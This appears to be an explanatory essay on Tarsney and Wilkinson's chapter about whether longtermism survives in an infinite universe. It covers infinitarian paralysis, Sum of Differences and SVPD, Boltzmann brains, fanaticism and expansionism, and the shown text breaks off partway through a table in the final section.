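# Longtermism in an Infinite World: Tarsney and Wilkinson on Infinite Value

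## Longtermism and the problem of infinite value

Longtermism is the thesis that the moral value of the actions open to us depends mainly on their possible effects on the far future. Its supporters argue that human civilisation could last for millions or billions of years and spread across much of the reachable universe, in which case future people would vastly outnumber those alive now. A very large future therefore seems to support longtermism, but the arithmetic behind this argument may fail if the future is infinite.

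In *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (2023), Christian Tarsney and Hayden Wilkinson ask whether the case for longtermism survives if the universe contains infinite value. They tentatively answer yes, but leave one large problem open. The paper dates back to at least 2022. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford issued it as a working paper in March 2023, and Oxford University Press published it in 2025 as chapter 6 of Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism*, an open-access volume whose contributors include both supporters and critics of longtermism.

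### The argument from risk-neutral totalism

The simplest argument for longtermism starts from a three-part axiology, a ranking of outcomes and risky options by how good they are.

Additivity means that the value of an outcome is the sum of the values at particular points within it, such as the welfare in each person's life. A thousand extra good lives add a thousand lives' worth of value, however many lives the world already contains. Impartiality means that every life gets the same weight in the sum, whether it is lived this century or a million years from now. So if most lives are in the far future, most of the value at stake is there too.

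That is not enough for longtermism, because nobody can steer the far future with any certainty. The argument therefore adds risk neutrality, the view that a risky option is worth the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one project saves a thousand lives for sure, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of bringing about a future with a trillion additional good lives. The second has an expected value of a million lives, a thousand times that of the first. If the future is big enough, small shifts in probability can outweigh large and certain benefits.

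Tarsney and Wilkinson call this package risk-neutral totalism. It includes more than total utilitarianism. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to the welfare of the badly off before adding up, also count as totalists in this sense. Philosophers have also argued for longtermism from averageist, egalitarian and risk-sensitive views. Those arguments have their own complications, and infinite worlds raise similar problems for them.

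Longtermism in this form is a claim about what would be best, and it leaves open what anyone ought to do. Tarsney and Wilkinson give the example of a murder that would prevent five others. A deontologist can grant that one murder is a better outcome than five and still hold that no one may commit that murder. Someone could likewise accept the whole argument above and deny that we have a duty to act on it.

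### Locations, outcomes and prospects

A *value location* is anything that carries value and can be matched up from one possible world to another. Candidates include persons, stages of a person's life, and positions in space and time. The basic framework works with any of these, but the choice matters a good deal later.

An *outcome* is a complete way the world could turn out. Each outcome O assigns every possible location l a local value, V(l), which is a number if the location exists in O and the symbol Ω if it does not. The sizes of differences between these numbers are meaningful, so one person's gain can be twice another's. The total value of an outcome, Tot(O), is the sum of the local values of all the locations that exist in it. Ω counts as 0 in sums, so a person's absence contributes the same amount as a life of exactly zero value.

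A *prospect* is a probability distribution over outcomes. It represents an option as an agent faces it, before they know the outcome.

According to risk-neutral totalism, if two outcomes both have finite totals, the first is at least as good as the second if and only if its total is at least as great. The same rule applies to the expected totals of two prospects when both are finite. The restriction to finite totals is deliberate, so the theory does not cover any case in which a total is infinite or undefined. The framework also allows two options to be incomparable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

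### Is the universe infinite?

The silence would be harmless if infinite worlds were a mathematician's fancy. Tarsney and Wilkinson give two physical reasons to take them seriously.

One comes from inflation, the theory that the early universe briefly expanded exponentially. In influential versions, inflation never stops everywhere at once and keeps producing new regions, or "bubbles", without end. The other comes from the standard cosmological model, in which space is flat and a constant dark energy, written Λ, drives the expansion for ever. Stars burn out and the universe approaches heat death, but on some versions of the model, random fluctuations still occasionally assemble a brain, or even a galaxy, out of the near-empty remains. Given endless time, this would happen infinitely often. Some physicists see this as a reason to reject those versions.

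Space may also be infinite. Knutzen explains in *Every History* that if a universe does not curve back on itself, has no edge and contains matter throughout, it has infinitely many regions the size of the one we can observe, and infinitely many near-copies of each of us.

Bamonti (2026), in *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?*, gives the usual bound on spatial curvature, which is that it contributes at most about one per cent to the universe's energy budget. This is consistent with an infinite flat space, but also with a slightly curved space that closes up on itself at some enormous distance, and no measurement of this kind could rule out the latter.

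Cosmologists now dispute whether dark energy is constant. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) is mapping tens of millions of galaxies, and its results suggest that dark energy is weakening with time. In the figures Bamonti cites, the signal ranges from 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which supernova data cosmologists add. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Dark Energy in the DESI Era*, review the evidence and judge it far from conclusive. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, reports that Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, is convinced that the expansion departs from the standard prediction, while the Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou is at least as confident that the DESI team has misread its data.

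If dark energy did fade, gravity might eventually reverse the expansion and the universe would collapse. Schilling calls this a remote possibility. A collapse would rule out infinite value arising from endless time, though a space that is infinite now would still contain infinitely many locations when it collapsed. Bamonti also argues against inferring the far future from present data, because a change in the law of gravity could produce exactly the same expansion history as a changing dark energy, and the two might not lead to the same end.

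More physicists favour inflation than any rival explanation of the early universe, but there is no consensus. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) polled 1,675 people through the American Physical Society's magazine in the summer of 2025. Inflation was the preferred explanation of the early universe's uniformity and flatness for 50.8 per cent of them. On the cause of the accelerating expansion, 25.9 per cent chose a time-varying dark energy and 24.0 per cent a constant one. *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (Chen, Halper and Afshordi, 2025) questioned 85 physicists at a conference in 2024, and 44 per cent chose inflation. The larger poll was open to anyone, and neither surveyed cosmologists about infinity. A physicist can accept inflation without accepting endless bubbles. *Inflation in a nutshell* (2026) describes new measurements that count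 against some of the leading inflationary models, possibly because the datasets conflict with one another.

So an infinite universe is a live hypothesis and no more than that. For the problem at hand, that is enough.

### Where simple addition breaks down

The obvious way to extend totalism is to apply the same rule without restricting it to finite totals. Tarsney and Wilkinson call the result *naive risk-neutral totalism* and use it as a foil.

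Suppose two outcomes have the same infinite set of locations in the same arrangement, but every location has value 1 in the first outcome and value 2 in the second.

| | l₁ | l₂ | l₃ | l₄ | … | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … | ∞ |
| Second outcome | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | … | ∞ |

Everyone in the second world is twice as well off, and nearly everyone would call it better. But on the naive view, the two worlds are equally good, since both totals are infinite and neither is greater.

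The problem is worse for practical decisions. If the world already contains infinite value, saving a life adds a finite amount to an infinite total, which leaves the total unchanged. Letting the person die leaves it unchanged too. If the world contains both infinite value and infinite disvalue, the total is undefined, because the sum depends on the order in which one adds the terms. In either case, no finite change makes the world better or worse, and we can apparently make only finite changes. This problem is called *infinitarian paralysis*. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) describes the threat it poses to consequentialist theories that add up value and to several other popular moral theories.

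Doubting the cosmology does not solve the problem. If you assign a probability of only 0.001 to a universe with infinite positive value, the expected total value of any option is 0.999 times some finite number plus 0.001 times infinity, which is infinity, so every option gets the same score. If you also assign some probability to a universe with infinite disvalue, the expectation becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. To avoid the problem, you would have to assign infinite universes a probability of exactly zero, and nothing in current physics comes close to supporting that.

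Tarsney and Wilkinson distinguish two ways that infinite value threatens longtermism. First, it might discredit the theory behind longtermism. To avoid paralysis, we might give up additivity, impartiality or risk neutrality, but the replacements tend to support longtermism less. For example, discounting future value at a steady rate can make the value of an endless future finite, but only by making the far future count for very little. Second, even if someone finds a sound way to extend totalism to infinite worlds, the extended theory might no longer recommend attention to the long term in our actual situation. Tarsney and Wilkinson's own extension compares options only at the locations where they differ.

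### Smith's nihilism

Quentin Smith accepted paralysis outright. In *Moral Realism and Infinite Spacetime Imply Moral Nihilism* (2003), he argued that nothing anyone does makes a moral difference. Almeida's *Two Challenges to Moral Nihilism* (2010) lays out the argument step by step.

Smith starts from an unusual premise, global moral realism, on which everything, including inanimate matter and empty space, has value whether or not anyone believes it does. He also assumes that value is additive and that space and future time are both infinite. Space then contains infinitely many equal cubes, and future time contains infinitely many equal intervals. Each cube has at least one unit of value in each interval, so the total is infinite. Smith defines an action as morally indifferent if it does not change the total value of the universe. Adding or subtracting any finite number leaves ℵ₀ (the size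 of the set of counting numbers) unchanged, so he concludes that every possible action is indifferent and that moral nihilism is true.

Smith concluded that being dead is worth more than having lived, because a life adds up to a finite amount of value, while the matter that made up the body goes on existing for ever. Smith also held that nobody has a right to life, and that the sense that our actions matter is an illusion that we evolved because we could not function without it.

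Two of these claims are easy to resist, but rejecting them does little to weaken the argument. Few people think that empty space has value, but as Almeida says, weaker utilitarian assumptions lead to much the same conclusion, since infinitely many people with good lives are enough. Smith's claim that observations show space to be hyperbolic (curved so that it never closes up) fits poorly with measurements that put it close to flat, but the argument would work just as well if space were infinite and flat.

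In one of his own two objections, Almeida imagines infinitely many people who start out in hell. The nth person stays for n seconds and then moves to heaven for good. At every moment infinitely many people are in hell and only finitely many are in heaven, yet every life is good on the whole, so the world is infinitely good. Almeida concludes that finite contributions can improve a world with infinite disvalue in it. I think this ingenious case misses Smith's claim, which concerns one action at a time, because the improvement here comes from infinitely many people together.

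 One person's finite contribution still leaves the total unchanged.

The other objection uses a road two miles long with infinitely many walls across it, each thinner and closer to the far end than the last. Each wall has one unit of value, and nothing else in the world has any. A bulldozer drives the length of the road and knocks down every wall in a finite time. On Smith's view, the loss of any single wall makes the world no worse. Almeida infers that the world with no walls is as good as the world with all of them, which is absurd. But this doesn't follow, because the transitivity of "equally good" only shows that the first world is as good as any world that a finite number of demolitions can reach, and the empty road is not among them. Smith could therefore reply, consistently, that each demolition is indifferent while the whole series is a catastrophe. Still, it is strange for a moral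 theory to imply that an agent could destroy everything of value through acts that each make the world no worse.

According to Tarsney and Wilkinson, most writers on infinite ethics treat the conclusion that no real option is better than any other as a *reductio*, a result so implausible that it refutes the premises behind it even without a formal contradiction. Smith is the exception. Knutzen argues in the style of G. E. Moore, who held that we can be surer of some common convictions than of any philosophical argument against them. In Knutzen's view, we have better grounds for believing that there is reason to help people in need than for believing that all of Smith's premises are true, so at least one of them is probably false.

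The appeal to everyday duties does not by itself identify the faulty premise, and a determined nihilist will say that it begs the question. Comparing a world with value 1 at every location to one with value 2 at every location gives a reason to reject Smith's definition of indifference without relying on those duties. The second world is better at every location, although the total is the same. If a world can improve without a change in its total, then an action that does not change the total may still matter.

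Knutzen gives a different argument for powerlessness, one that does not depend on totals. In an infinite universe, every physically possible finite history occurs somewhere. If you help a woman named Ayumi, some near-copy of you elsewhere fails to help a near-copy of her, and your choice does not change how often each thing happens across the universe. You therefore make a difference locally but not to the world as a whole. Knutzen concludes only that duties to promote value must apply to our own local history, not that nothing matters. The argument has force against anyone who judges a world by its overall pattern of value, but much less against someone who compares worlds location by location, since Ayumi is better off in one of them and no one else need be worse off.

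## Tarsney and Wilkinson's answer: compare only what differs

Tarsney and Wilkinson avoid infinitarian paralysis by finding the difference in value between two worlds at each location and then adding up those differences. Everything that is the same in both worlds cancels out.

### Adding up the differences

Their principle for outcomes is *Sum of Differences*, or SoD. Outcome O₁ is better than outcome O₂ if

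Σ (V₁(l) − V₂(l)) > 0,

where the sum runs over every possible location l and comes out the same in whatever order you add the terms. It can be a finite positive number or +∞. If it is exactly 0, the outcomes are equally good. Absent locations count as 0, as before.

| | l₁ | l₂ | l₃ | l₄ | l₅ | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| O₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Difference | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | … |

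Both totals are infinite, but the differences add up to 1, so O₁ is better. You get the same answer by adding up only the values at the three locations where the outcomes differ, which gives 2 for O₁ and 1 for O₂.

The condition about order matters because rearranging an infinite sum can change its total. Suppose the differences are +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on forever. In that order, the running total alternates between 1 and 0. If you take two gains for every loss, it climbs to +∞, and if you take two losses for every gain, it falls to −∞, although neither world has changed. People do not come in a natural order, so a verdict that depended on the order would be arbitrary. To check whether SoD applies, we can add up the gains and the losses separately. It applies if at least one of these totals is finite, and gives no verdict if both are infinite.

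In *Infinite aggregation and risk*, Wilkinson (2020) defends nearly the same principle, called Additivity, for worlds that contain the same locations. In Wilkinson's example, you can save either one person or five others from a painful death in an infinite world. The outcomes differ only for these six people, and their subtotals are 1 and 5.

Lauwers and Vallentyne showed that this principle follows from three assumptions, as long as betterness is transitive. The first is Pareto: a world with at least as much value at every location is at least as good, and better if it has more value somewhere. The second is separability: adding the same pattern of local values to both worlds never changes their ranking. The third is that worlds with finite totals are ranked by those totals. By separability, we can subtract the worse-looking world from both, which leaves us comparing the pattern of differences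 with a world that has 0 everywhere. If the differences add up to a finite number, the rule for finite totals gives the ranking. If they add up to +∞, we can trim the gains until their total is finite but still larger than the losses. The trimmed pattern is better than zero by the rule for finite totals, and the untrimmed pattern is better than the trimmed one by Pareto.

That is why almost every proposal for extending totalism to infinite worlds implies SoD. Tarsney and Wilkinson know of only three exceptions (Liedekerke and Lauwers's, Clark's, and Bader's), and all three violate Pareto for every kind of location.

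A more recent proposal, from Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), agrees with SoD in nearly all the cases it covers. Ord assigns infinite sums exact values among the hyperreals, a number system that includes infinitely large and infinitely small numbers. For example, 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals ω, 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω, and an extra 7 units at one location raises a sum by exactly 7. The two methods differ slightly when a loss of 1 comes with gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. These cancel exactly under SoD but leave an infinitesimal loss in the hyperreals, which Ord allows us to round away. Ord's method also needs locations with an order or a position, such as moments in time, and Ord sees no way to apply it to a bare set of persons.

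The same idea can be applied to other axiologies. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, note that prioritarians need only replace welfare with an increasing function of welfare. Average utilitarians who can affect a finite part of an infinite population can value each life at its welfare minus the background population's average welfare. The average utilitarian method works only if an infinite population has a well-defined average.

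### From outcomes to prospects

For prospects, Tarsney and Wilkinson add a second principle, *Sum of Value-Probability Differences*, or SVPD. For each location l and each amount of value v, take the probability that l has value v under one prospect, subtract the same probability under the other, and multiply by v. Prospect P₁ is better than P₂ if

Σ v × (P₁(V(l) = v) − P₂(V(l) = v)) > 0,

where the sum now runs over all pairs of a value and a location, and again must not depend on the order. In their example, each prospect leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability.

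| | Probability | l₁ | l₂ | l₃ | l₄ | l₅ | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
| | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |
| P₂ | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | … |
| | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |

At l₁, value 2 is certain under P₁ and has a probability of 0.5 under P₂, which contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 in favour of P₁. Location l₂ contributes another 1, and l₃ contributes −1. The sum is 1, so P₁ is better. Equivalently, the expected subtotal over these three locations is 3 for P₁ and 2 for P₂. (The working paper prints "P₁" for both.)

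From l₄ onwards, every location has a 50 per cent chance of value 1 under either prospect, so none of them contributes to the comparison. Your choice could still affect the value at all of these infinitely many locations. For example, a coin toss might give them value 1 on heads if you choose P₁ but on tails if you choose P₂.

When two options differ in the local prospects of only finitely many locations, SVPD therefore lets us compare expected subtotals over those locations and ignore everything else. The ordinary case for longtermism still holds. In the earlier choice between a thousand lives for sure and a one-in-a-million chance of a trillion, the long shot is still ahead by 999,000 expected lives in an infinite universe, as long as everyone else's prospects are the same either way. A small probability of an infinite universe also no longer dominates the calculation, because it contributes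 equally to both options and cancels location by location.

SVPD is about as uncontroversial as SoD, partly because it avoids a dispute about when to take expectations. Arntzenius, Bostrom and Meacham calculate the expected value at each location, then add across locations. Wilkinson compares whole outcomes, then takes expectations. These methods sometimes conflict, but never in a case where SVPD applies.

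### Can anyone affect a fixed future?

In 2025 a critic objected that the chapter's argument rests on a confused picture of time. The critic argued that a theory that gives all times equal weight goes naturally with eternalism, the view that past, present and future are equally real parts of an unchanging four-dimensional block. But if the future is already there, the critic continued, nobody can change it, and singling out an "affectable" part makes no sense.

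The objection misunderstands the role of "affectable". SoD and SVPD both sum over all locations, with no clause about affectability, and locations with the same value or the same prospects contribute zero. The principles compare complete possible histories, or the probabilities of such histories supposing the agent does a certain thing, so neither requires a future that changes. An eternalist can accept all of this. There is one actual block, your act is part of it, and if you had acted otherwise, a different block would have been actual.

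Impartiality between times does not presuppose eternalism either. It concerns how much a life counts, so someone who believes that only the present exists can still give a child born in the year 3000 the same weight as a child born today. If a fixed future made it impossible to affect anything, it would also be impossible to save a child drowning in a pond, since that rescue is in the future too. The objection would then apply to all action, whether or not the world is infinite.

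### How far our effects reach

Whether SVPD vindicates longtermism in practice depends on physics. Tarsney and Wilkinson point to two limits on our influence. Heat death will end life as we know it after a finite time, and the effects of our actions cannot spread faster than light.

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates the size of the region we can reach. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, a signal that leaves Earth today can never reach anything now more than 16.5 billion light years away. The sphere within that distance contains roughly 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those we can observe. In about 150 billion years, expansion will cut off our small group of galaxies from the others. These figures assume that the acceleration continues, which is in some doubt because of the dispute about dark energy.

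A finite region could still hold infinite value if life in it never ended. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman argue that it must end. A civilisation in an accelerating universe can access only a finite volume, even given infinite time, and they infer that it can process only a finite amount of information. If consciousness is a form of computation, the civilisation's lifetime is finite too. It could process more information by waiting for the universe to cool, because erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, but the cooling has a limit. Ord puts the minimum temperature at about 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, which the universe will reach in about 1.4 trillion years.

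The faint radiation that sets this floor might also occasionally assemble a brain after heat death. Physicists call these Boltzmann brains, and their memories would be false. In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, Carroll (2017) estimates that a working brain needs at least 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons, and that fluctuations would bring them together at a rate of about e to the power of −10⁶⁶. This number is so small that it makes no practical difference whether the rate is per second or per billion years. Even at this rate, such brains would form given endless time.

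Small changes in gravity or electric fields can alter random fluctuations, so what we do now may well determine which brains appear and what they experience. Tarsney and Wilkinson consider this by far the closest to established physics of all the ways our actions might have infinite effects. If our actions do have these effects, outcomes would differ at infinitely many locations, with gains at some and losses at others, and SoD would probably not rank them.

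The prospects are different, because nobody has any evidence that giving to charity today makes a happy brain more likely than a miserable one at any particular place in the extremely distant future. Carroll makes a related point about memory. If a photograph of a birthday party fluctuates into existence, it does not follow that the party happened. It is just as hard to see how anyone could predict the photograph from the party. Our choice works like the coin toss in the example of P₁ and P₂, so SVPD lets us ignore the brains.

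This reply depends on using epistemic probabilities, as Tarsney and Wilkinson do. These are the probabilities it is rational for an agent to assign on their evidence. If objective chances mattered instead, an act might shift the chances at infinitely many locations in ways that no one could discover. The reply also requires the probabilities to match exactly, or to differ by amounts that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. A constant shift of one in a trillion trillion, repeated at infinitely many locations, is still an infinite effect. Exact equality is plausible because the agent has no reason to favour one option, but it is an assumption about how to reason from ignorance rather than a consequence of physics.

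Boltzmann brains may never exist. Carroll argues that the vacuum may settle into a state in which nothing really happens, and that we should in any case reject theories on which most observers are Boltzmann brains. We could not have good reason to believe such a theory, since it would imply that our evidence for it is probably an illusion. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) disputes this, arguing that observers who start from a suitable inductive prior would take themselves to be ordinary even if they knew that the universe was full of such brains. A decline in dark energy might not remove the problem, because *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality* (2025) predicts that quantum uncertainty would produce similar "freak observers" in the empty space that remained. But if SVPD lets us ignore the brains, longtermists do not need to know who is right.

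### Routes to infinite predictable effects

Other hypotheses are harder to set aside. In Smolin's theory of cosmological natural selection, one universe can give rise to others. Tarsney and Wilkinson raise the possibility that our descendants will learn to create these "baby universes" on purpose. Krauss and Starkman's *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* concludes that eternal life is implausible in any universe, but mentions baby universes as a possible loophole. Our descendants might also perform a supertask, an infinite number of computations in a finite time, and use it to simulate infinitely many minds. A supertask would violate the limits on computation above, but few people would give those limits a probability of exactly 1.

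Vacuum decay could have a similar effect by destroying potential value. In the process Carroll describes, a bubble of lower-energy vacuum forms and spreads at nearly the speed of light, leaving no structure behind. A civilisation that could trigger such a bubble could predictably prevent infinitely many Boltzmann brains from existing.

Each of these technologies requires that humanity or its successors survive for a long time. Making it slightly more likely that we get through this century therefore makes it slightly more likely that infinitely many people will exist. Influencing the values of a future civilisation may change what it does with these technologies. An everyday choice, such as what to eat for breakfast, presumably does neither. Tarsney and Wilkinson recognise that the hardest problems of infinite ethics may therefore arise in exactly the choices to which longtermism is meant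 to apply.

Evidential decision theory would extend the problem to everyday decisions. It values an option by what your choosing it would be evidence for, as well as by what it would cause. In an infinite space, your choice is evidence about what your near-copies choose. If you help Ayumi, the woman in Knutzen's example, you learn that infinitely many of them are probably helping too. Tarsney and Wilkinson mostly assume a causal theory, on which only effects matter, but they note that even a little credence in the evidential theory may be enough to give every option infinite stakes. They take this to reinforce their conclusion that our choices may affect infinitely many prospects. It also makes their category of safe, ordinary decisions much smaller, since even your choice of breakfast is evidence about what your near-copies choose.

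### When infinite effects are easy to rank

Two options can differ at infinitely many locations and still be comparable. If you improve one life by 1/2, the next by 1/4, the next by 1/8 and so on, the gains add up to 1. Tarsney and Wilkinson also give cases where the sum is infinite but the options are easy to rank. Suppose an infinite population, each with a life of value 1, has a 0.50 probability of existing under P₃ and a 0.51 probability under P₄. Otherwise none of them exists. Each location contributes 1 × 0.01 in favour of P₄ and there are no losses, so the sum is +∞ in any order and P₄ is better.

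SVPD fails in another case that looks just as easy. Under both prospects, the population has a 0.1 probability of existing. P₅ splits that probability evenly between a world where everyone has value 2 and a world where everyone has value 1. P₆ shifts 0.001 of the probability from the worse world to the better one. P₆ is clearly better, but each location contributes one positive and one negative term. With infinitely many locations, the positive terms sum to infinity and the negative terms to negative infinity, so the total depends on the order in which the terms are added.

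The remedy is to measure value at each location from a baseline. In the baseline-adjusted version of SVPD, one prospect is better than another if there is some outcome O_b for which

Σ (v − V_b(l)) × (P₆(V(l) = v) − P₅(V(l) = v)) > 0

in any order, here with P₆ as the better prospect. The baseline value comes off v before you multiply by the difference in probability. If O_b is the world where everyone has value 1, the negative terms disappear:

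| Value at a location | Probability under P₅ | Probability under P₆ | SVPD term | Term with baseline 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.051 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.049 | −0.001 | 0 |
| Does not exist | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |

Each location now contributes +0.001 and nothing else, so the sum is +∞ and P₆ is better.

We can safely choose whichever baseline gives an answer, because no two baselines can give opposite answers. The changes in probability at any one location add up to zero, since any probability that one value gains must come from others. Subtracting a constant from every value therefore doesn't change the location's net contribution, which is 0.001 in this case with or without the baseline. The baseline changes only how that contribution divides into gains and losses, and thus whether the whole sum depends on the order in which we add the terms.

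### Longtermism and fanaticism

In both cases the better prospect is infinitely better, so no finite loss can reverse the ranking. Suppose that choosing P₄ over P₃ also meant losing a billion good lives for certain. The sum would be −1,000,000,000 + ∞, which is still +∞. It would still be +∞ if the probability were 10⁻³⁰ instead of 0.01. Tarsney and Wilkinson accept that any infinite axiology in the spirit of risk-neutral totalism should be fanatical, meaning that any shift in probability from an infinitely worse outcome to an infinitely better one takes priority over every finite consideration.

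This strengthens the case for longtermism, because almost all the infinite effects we might have are in the far future. They would need either endless time or technology that no one will have for a very long time. Tarsney and Wilkinson add a rough general argument. Suppose you already believe that your options differ more in their far-future effects than in their near-term ones. Discovering that the far-future effects extend to infinitely many locations is unlikely to make those far-future differences smaller, provided you can still compare the options.

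They mention one possible exception, the chance of an infinitely good or bad afterlife. Whether that counts for or against longtermism depends on whether an afterlife takes place in time, and whether that time comes after ours. The example also shows how hard fanaticism is to accept, because a totalist who defers to infinite stakes has no principled way to take speculative physics seriously while ignoring religious claims about an afterlife. The strengthened argument also gives a different reason to care about the future from the one most longtermists start with. On this argument, even a remote chance of baby universes vastly outweighs the billions of years in which our descendants might live among the stars, so a policy that helped those descendants but even slightly reduced that chance would make things worse.

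Some writers doubt that the implication is as alarming as it sounds. In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith finds it natural to think that helping infinitely many people matters infinitely more than helping finitely many, but he compares this with the belief that humanity's long-term future matters a great deal, which people can hold without becoming indifferent to the present. The comparison is reassuring about how people behave, but the theory still ranks the same options highest. Ord, whose hyperreal theory is also fanatical, observes that very large finite stakes cause similar trouble, so infinity may not be the source of the problem. Ignoring sufficiently small probabilities would avoid fanaticism, but it means abandoning risk neutrality. Ord's best guess is that there are limits on how much morality can demand, so we may sometimes permissibly choose an option that is not the best. We would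 then have no duty to spend everything on baby universes, though creating them would still be the better option.

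## Hard cases and expansionism

SVPD gives no verdict when a choice creates infinite total gains at some locations and infinite total losses at others. Tarsney and Wilkinson give three examples. In the table, Ω again marks a location that does not exist. For P₇ to P₁₀, the remaining probability is the probability that none of the locations exists.

| Prospect | Probability | l₁ | l₂ | l₃ | l₄ | l₅ | … |
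|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₇ | 0.50 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | … |
| P₈ | 0.51 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | … |
| P₉ | 0.50 | 1 | Ω | −1 | Ω | 1 | … |
| P₁₀ | 0.50 | Ω | 1 | Ω | −1 | Ω | … |
| P₁₁ | 0.50 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 | … |
| | 0.50 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | … |
| P₁₂ | 0.51 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 | … |
| | 0.49 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | … |

P₇ and P₈ concern a population, perhaps in a baby universe, that will contain infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones if it exists. P₈ makes it slightly more likely to exist than P₇ does. Each location with a good life gains 0.01 in expected value, and each location with a bad life loses 0.01.

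P₉ and P₁₀ offer the same chance of the same mixture of lives, but no individual belongs to both populations. Tarsney and Wilkinson warn that counting only how many locations have each value conflicts with Pareto. This method is the natural way to generalise the tempting judgement that the two prospects are equally good.

In P₁₁ and P₁₂ the population is certain to exist, and your choice slightly affects its institutions. P₁₂ moves one percentage point of probability from a fairly equal society to a less equal one. Half the locations lose 0.01 and the other half gain 0.02.

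Changing the baseline does not help in any of these cases, because it leaves each location's net contribution unchanged, and some of those contributions are positive while others are negative.

Whether a real choice has this structure depends partly on what counts as the same location. Suppose a future population would contain humans with good lives and animals with bad ones. If each location is necessarily human or necessarily not, making this population more likely helps infinitely many locations and harms infinitely many others. If locations are points in spacetime, which a human or an animal could occupy, the effect may be much the same at every location, in which case there is no trade-off.

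### Why incomparability is the main threat

Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that a correct extension of risk-neutral totalism will either leave the case for longtermism intact or undermine it through widespread incomparability.

Finite considerations cannot resolve the comparison. If you add a billion lives saved this century to P₇, the sum still has infinitely many positive terms and infinitely many negative ones. Making the infinite population far less likely doesn't help, because a shift of 10⁻³⁰ in its probability causes the same problem as a shift of 0.01. So a longtermist who gives even a tiny probability to baby universes with mixed populations may be unable to say that preventing human extinction improves the world's prospects.

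The problem would disappear if the small probabilities cancelled out, as they plausibly do for Boltzmann brains. But it is hard to believe that human survival has no effect on whether anyone ever builds a baby universe. A stronger axiology might also solve the problem by ranking more of these cases.

### Adding value outwards from a point

SVPD ignores where locations are. Expansionism, which Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed in 1997, uses their arrangement to decide the order of addition. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, defends a version that applies to space and time. You pick a starting point p, draw a sphere of radius r around it in four dimensions, and add up the differences in value inside. World W₁ is better than W₂ if, for every starting point p, there is some radius beyond which

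Σ (V₁(x) − V₂(x)) > 0,

where the sum covers all points x within distance r of p. If the sum instead settles at exactly 0 from every starting point, the worlds are equally good.

In *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, Wilkinson illustrates the method with two worlds from Vallentyne and Kagan. The first has happy lives spread evenly across infinite space at every time from t = 1 onwards. The second has the same spread at t = 0 only. Both totals are infinite, and SoD cannot rank the worlds because each has infinitely many lives where the other has none. But suppose space has one dimension, with one life at each grid point. A circle of radius 10 around a life at t = 0 contains 148 lives from the first world and 21 from the second. The gap widens as the circle grows, wherever you centre it, so the first world is better.

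The same method can be tried on the three hard cases. These illustrations are not from Tarsney and Wilkinson's chapter. They assume that the locations lie at equal intervals along a line that begins at l₁, and they compare expected values at each location. The table shows the running totals, scaled to whole numbers.

| Locations counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
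| P₁₂ minus P₁₁ | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | … |
| P₈ minus P₇ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
| P₁₀ minus P₉ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | … |

For P₁₁ and P₁₂, the differences are −1, +2, −1, +2 and so on. Any stretch of four or more neighbouring locations has a positive total, so P₁₂ eventually comes out ahead from every starting point. The other two running totals never settle, and the basic principle gives no ranking.

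Wilkinson finds the same gap in a more everyday case. A kingdom that will last forever must choose between two dates, half a year apart, for an annual festival. The later date would make the first festival very slightly better. As the sphere grows, the date with more total value inside it keeps switching, so the basic principle cannot rank the two dates.

Under Wilkinson's stronger principle, the size and duration of each lead also matter. The principle adds up the area under the graph of the running total, and one world is better if that area grows to +∞ from every starting point. The earlier festival therefore wins. Wilkinson defends this result by pointing out that a delay of a full year would remove one festival. On the line above, the stronger principle ranks P₈ over P₇ and makes P₉ and P₁₀ equally good. However, P₈ wins only because the line happens to begin with a good life, which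 is a strange thing for the value of an infinite population to depend on. If the line began with a bad life, P₇ would win, and if it had no beginning, the two would be equally good.

### Persons or points in spacetime

The ranking of P₁₂ above P₁₁ also depends on where people live. Suppose the same people were arranged differently, so that three who lose 0.01 came before each person who gains 0.02. The differences would then be −1, −1, −1, +2, repeated forever, and P₁₁ would rank above P₁₂, although nobody's prospects had changed.

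This is an instance of a general conflict, which James Cain pointed out in 1995. Wilkinson illustrates the conflict with infinitely many dancers in a line, who can perform either of two dances. Each dancer gets the same value from both, but the dances put them in different places.

| Position | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | … |
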